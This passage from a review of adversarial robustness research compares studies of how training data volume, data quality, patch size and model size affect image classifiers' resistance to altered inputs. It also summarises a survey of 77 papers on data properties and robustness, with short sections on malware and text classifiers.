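Zimmerli and colleagues say that most CLIP models did worse than their data volume predicts, and suggest that poor-quality web data is the reason. In the published results, only the small models did worse. The five CLIP models with about 150 million parameters had rates roughly 4 to 14 points above the line for data volume, while the seven larger ones were 1 to 8 points below it. The larger models were also trained on web images, so the quality of those images can't be the whole explanation.

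The three worst CLIP models all divide a picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which are larger than the patches the others use. Patch size also mattered for two ordinary vision transformers with the same training data and number of parameters. The rate was 31.8% with 16-pixel patches and 39.7% with 32-pixel patches. CLIP had the further disadvantage of classifying ImageNet pictures without any training on ImageNet labels.

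Filtering a dataset for quality can also make a model less robust to some image changes. Two CLIP ViT-L/14 models had nearly the same average rate, 24.0% when trained on a quality-filtered dataset of 2 billion images and 24.3% when trained on MetaCLIP's 2.5 billion. The model trained on filtered data did better under colour changes but worse under the strongest circles, where its rate was 87.7%, compared with 77.3% for the MetaCLIP model. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects, which would mean that it improved the average picture but reduced the dataset's coverage.

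Coverage would also explain why larger datasets helped more with some alterations than others. For each tenfold increase in images, the attack success rate fell by about 11 points for artistic renditions and by an average of 1.5 points for the other five families (calculated from the published results). Web collections contain many drawings and paintings, so they probably include pictures similar to the renditions tested. The kinds of noise and blur used in these tests are rarer in training sets of any size.

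These rates don't measure robust accuracy, because Zimmerli and colleagues didn't use gradient-based attacks or search for the worst change to each picture. DINOv2-G's rate averaged 10.3% but reached 26.6% under the strongest circles, and a white-box attack could raise it much further. In the trigger experiments described earlier, PGD reduced an ordinarily trained ImageNet network's accuracy to 0.1%.

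The comparison with people is also limited by its small sample. Six participants each classified 25 pictures at each mask strength, giving 150 answers per level. Their 93.3% accuracy under the strongest mask has a margin of error of at least 4 points, so their lead of 6 to 7 points over the two best models is suggestive but imprecise.

### Why data volume looks minor in one study and decisive in another

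Prach and Lampert found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance, but it has almost no weight in the formula of Zimmerli and colleagues. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things in different kinds of model.

Prach and Lampert measured certified robust accuracy, the share of pictures a classifier provably gets right under every change with an L2 norm up to about 0.14. Zimmerli and colleagues measured attack success rate, or how often a fixed set of alterations turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If more data only improves accuracy on unaltered pictures, certified robust accuracy can rise while the attack success rate stays the same.

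The training methods also differed. Prach and Lampert trained networks to give the same answer when an image changed slightly, so the networks learned something about robustness from each extra image. With ordinary training, a larger dataset can also make faint, non-robust patterns easier to learn.

Only Prach and Lampert controlled the amount of data. They drew random subsets of one dataset and kept the computation equal, so differences in the data's contents can't easily explain their result. Zimmerli and colleagues studied models that had already been trained, where a larger dataset usually came with different images, a different network and a different training method.

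The range of training set sizes also matters. Prach and Lampert's subsets had at most tens of thousands of images, while the smallest training set in the other study had 1.2 million. The gains from extra data may shrink as training sets grow, although Prach and Lampert still saw improvement when they added up to a million generated images. Their networks could already fit all the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, so a larger network would probably have added little without the generated images. They expect larger networks to help once the data grow by a few orders of magnitude. When they call data the main factor, they are comparing it with computation and network type, not with differences in network size as large as the fiftyfold range among the DINOv2 models.

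The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues is a better guide to the relative importance of data and model size under worst-case attacks, because it varied both and used a gradient-based attack. In its formula, the losses from limited data and limited model size shrink at nearly the same rate. This result fits neither the view that data volume hardly matters nor the view that it matters most.

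### A survey of 77 studies

Xiong and colleagues compared published studies instead of models. In May 2023 they searched leading conferences and journals in machine learning, computer vision, computational linguistics and security for work on data and adversarial robustness. The search returned 4,359 unique papers. Four of the researchers tested their selection rules on two samples of 40 papers, then divided up the rest. A second reader checked the doubtful cases. The team kept 71 papers and found six more in the reference lists.

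They grouped the findings under eight properties of data:

| Property | Meaning | Reported link with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | How many training examples there are | Robust accuracy needs more examples than standard accuracy |
| Dimensionality | How many values each input has | More values usually make attacks easier |
| Distribution | How the inputs are spread | Nearly black-and-white data need fewer examples than Gaussian data |
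| Density | How close together the inputs of a class are | Adversarial examples are common in sparse regions |
| Concentration | How fast a region of errors grows as its boundary moves outward | Fast growth limits the robustness of every classifier |
| Separation | How far apart the classes are | Greater distance helps |
| Label quality | How correct and detailed the labels are | Wrong labels do harm, and finer labels help |
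| Domain-specific properties | For images, how quickly pixel values change from place to place | A mixture of fine and coarse patterns helps |

Xiong and colleagues report that the papers mostly agree on the direction of these effects. But the survey doesn't combine their results to estimate the size of each effect, and studies that find a property makes no difference are less likely to be published. The survey also leaves out data poisoning, so it can't show how much the trustworthiness of a dataset matters.

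Their main criticism is that most of the papers examine one property at a time. Robi Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for instance, found that for linear classifiers, the number of extra examples needed for robustness grows with the number of input values when the attack budget is close to the distance between the classes. When the classes are much further apart than the budget, the extra requirement disappears. An experiment that varied only the number of input values could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on how far apart its classes were.

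Many of the proofs also assume simple data, such as two Gaussian classes with equal spread and equal shares of wrong labels. Real datasets are harder to describe, and researchers don't always measure the same property the same way. Some define the distance between two classes as the total movement needed to turn one set of inputs into the other. Others use only the closest pairs, so a few unusual images can change the result. Two studies of "separation" could therefore rank the same datasets differently.

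### Malware, medical images and text

Most of the 77 papers report experiments only on images, which may partly reflect how Xiong and colleagues chose the papers. Their search of four leading security conferences returned 279 papers, but none met the criteria, which excluded work that focused on attacks or models rather than data.

Findings about images may not apply to malware detection, where a classifier often receives a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a program uses a certain function. With features coded as 0 or 1, an L-infinity budget below 1 allows no changes, while a budget of 1 lets the attacker change every feature. An L2 budget limits the number of changes, since changing k features gives an L2 distance of √k, but it treats all features alike, even those whose change would stop the program from working. One attack suited to such data adds or removes features according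 to how common they are in harmless programs.

Studies have linked simpler images to both greater and lesser robustness. Shafahi and colleagues linked them to greater robustness when they compared MNIST with CIFAR-10. Xiong and colleagues describe work by Ma and co-workers, who found that networks pre-trained on natural photographs were less robust when applied to medical images. Ma and co-workers attribute this partly to the relative simplicity of medical images, which lets a large network overfit to noise outside the diseased area. Both can be true if simple images make a robust classifier possible but a network designed for complicated photographs doesn't learn it.

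The survey includes a study of text classifiers that choose from an extremely large set of labels, most of which have few examples. The classifiers were less robust on the rare labels, and the researchers recommend giving those labels more weight in training. This agrees with image studies in which classes with few examples were easier to attack.

Model size may affect robustness differently for text. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikolaus Howe and co-workers in which larger language models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. For a model of fixed size, extra computation currently helps the attacker more than the defender, but larger models gain more from defensive training.
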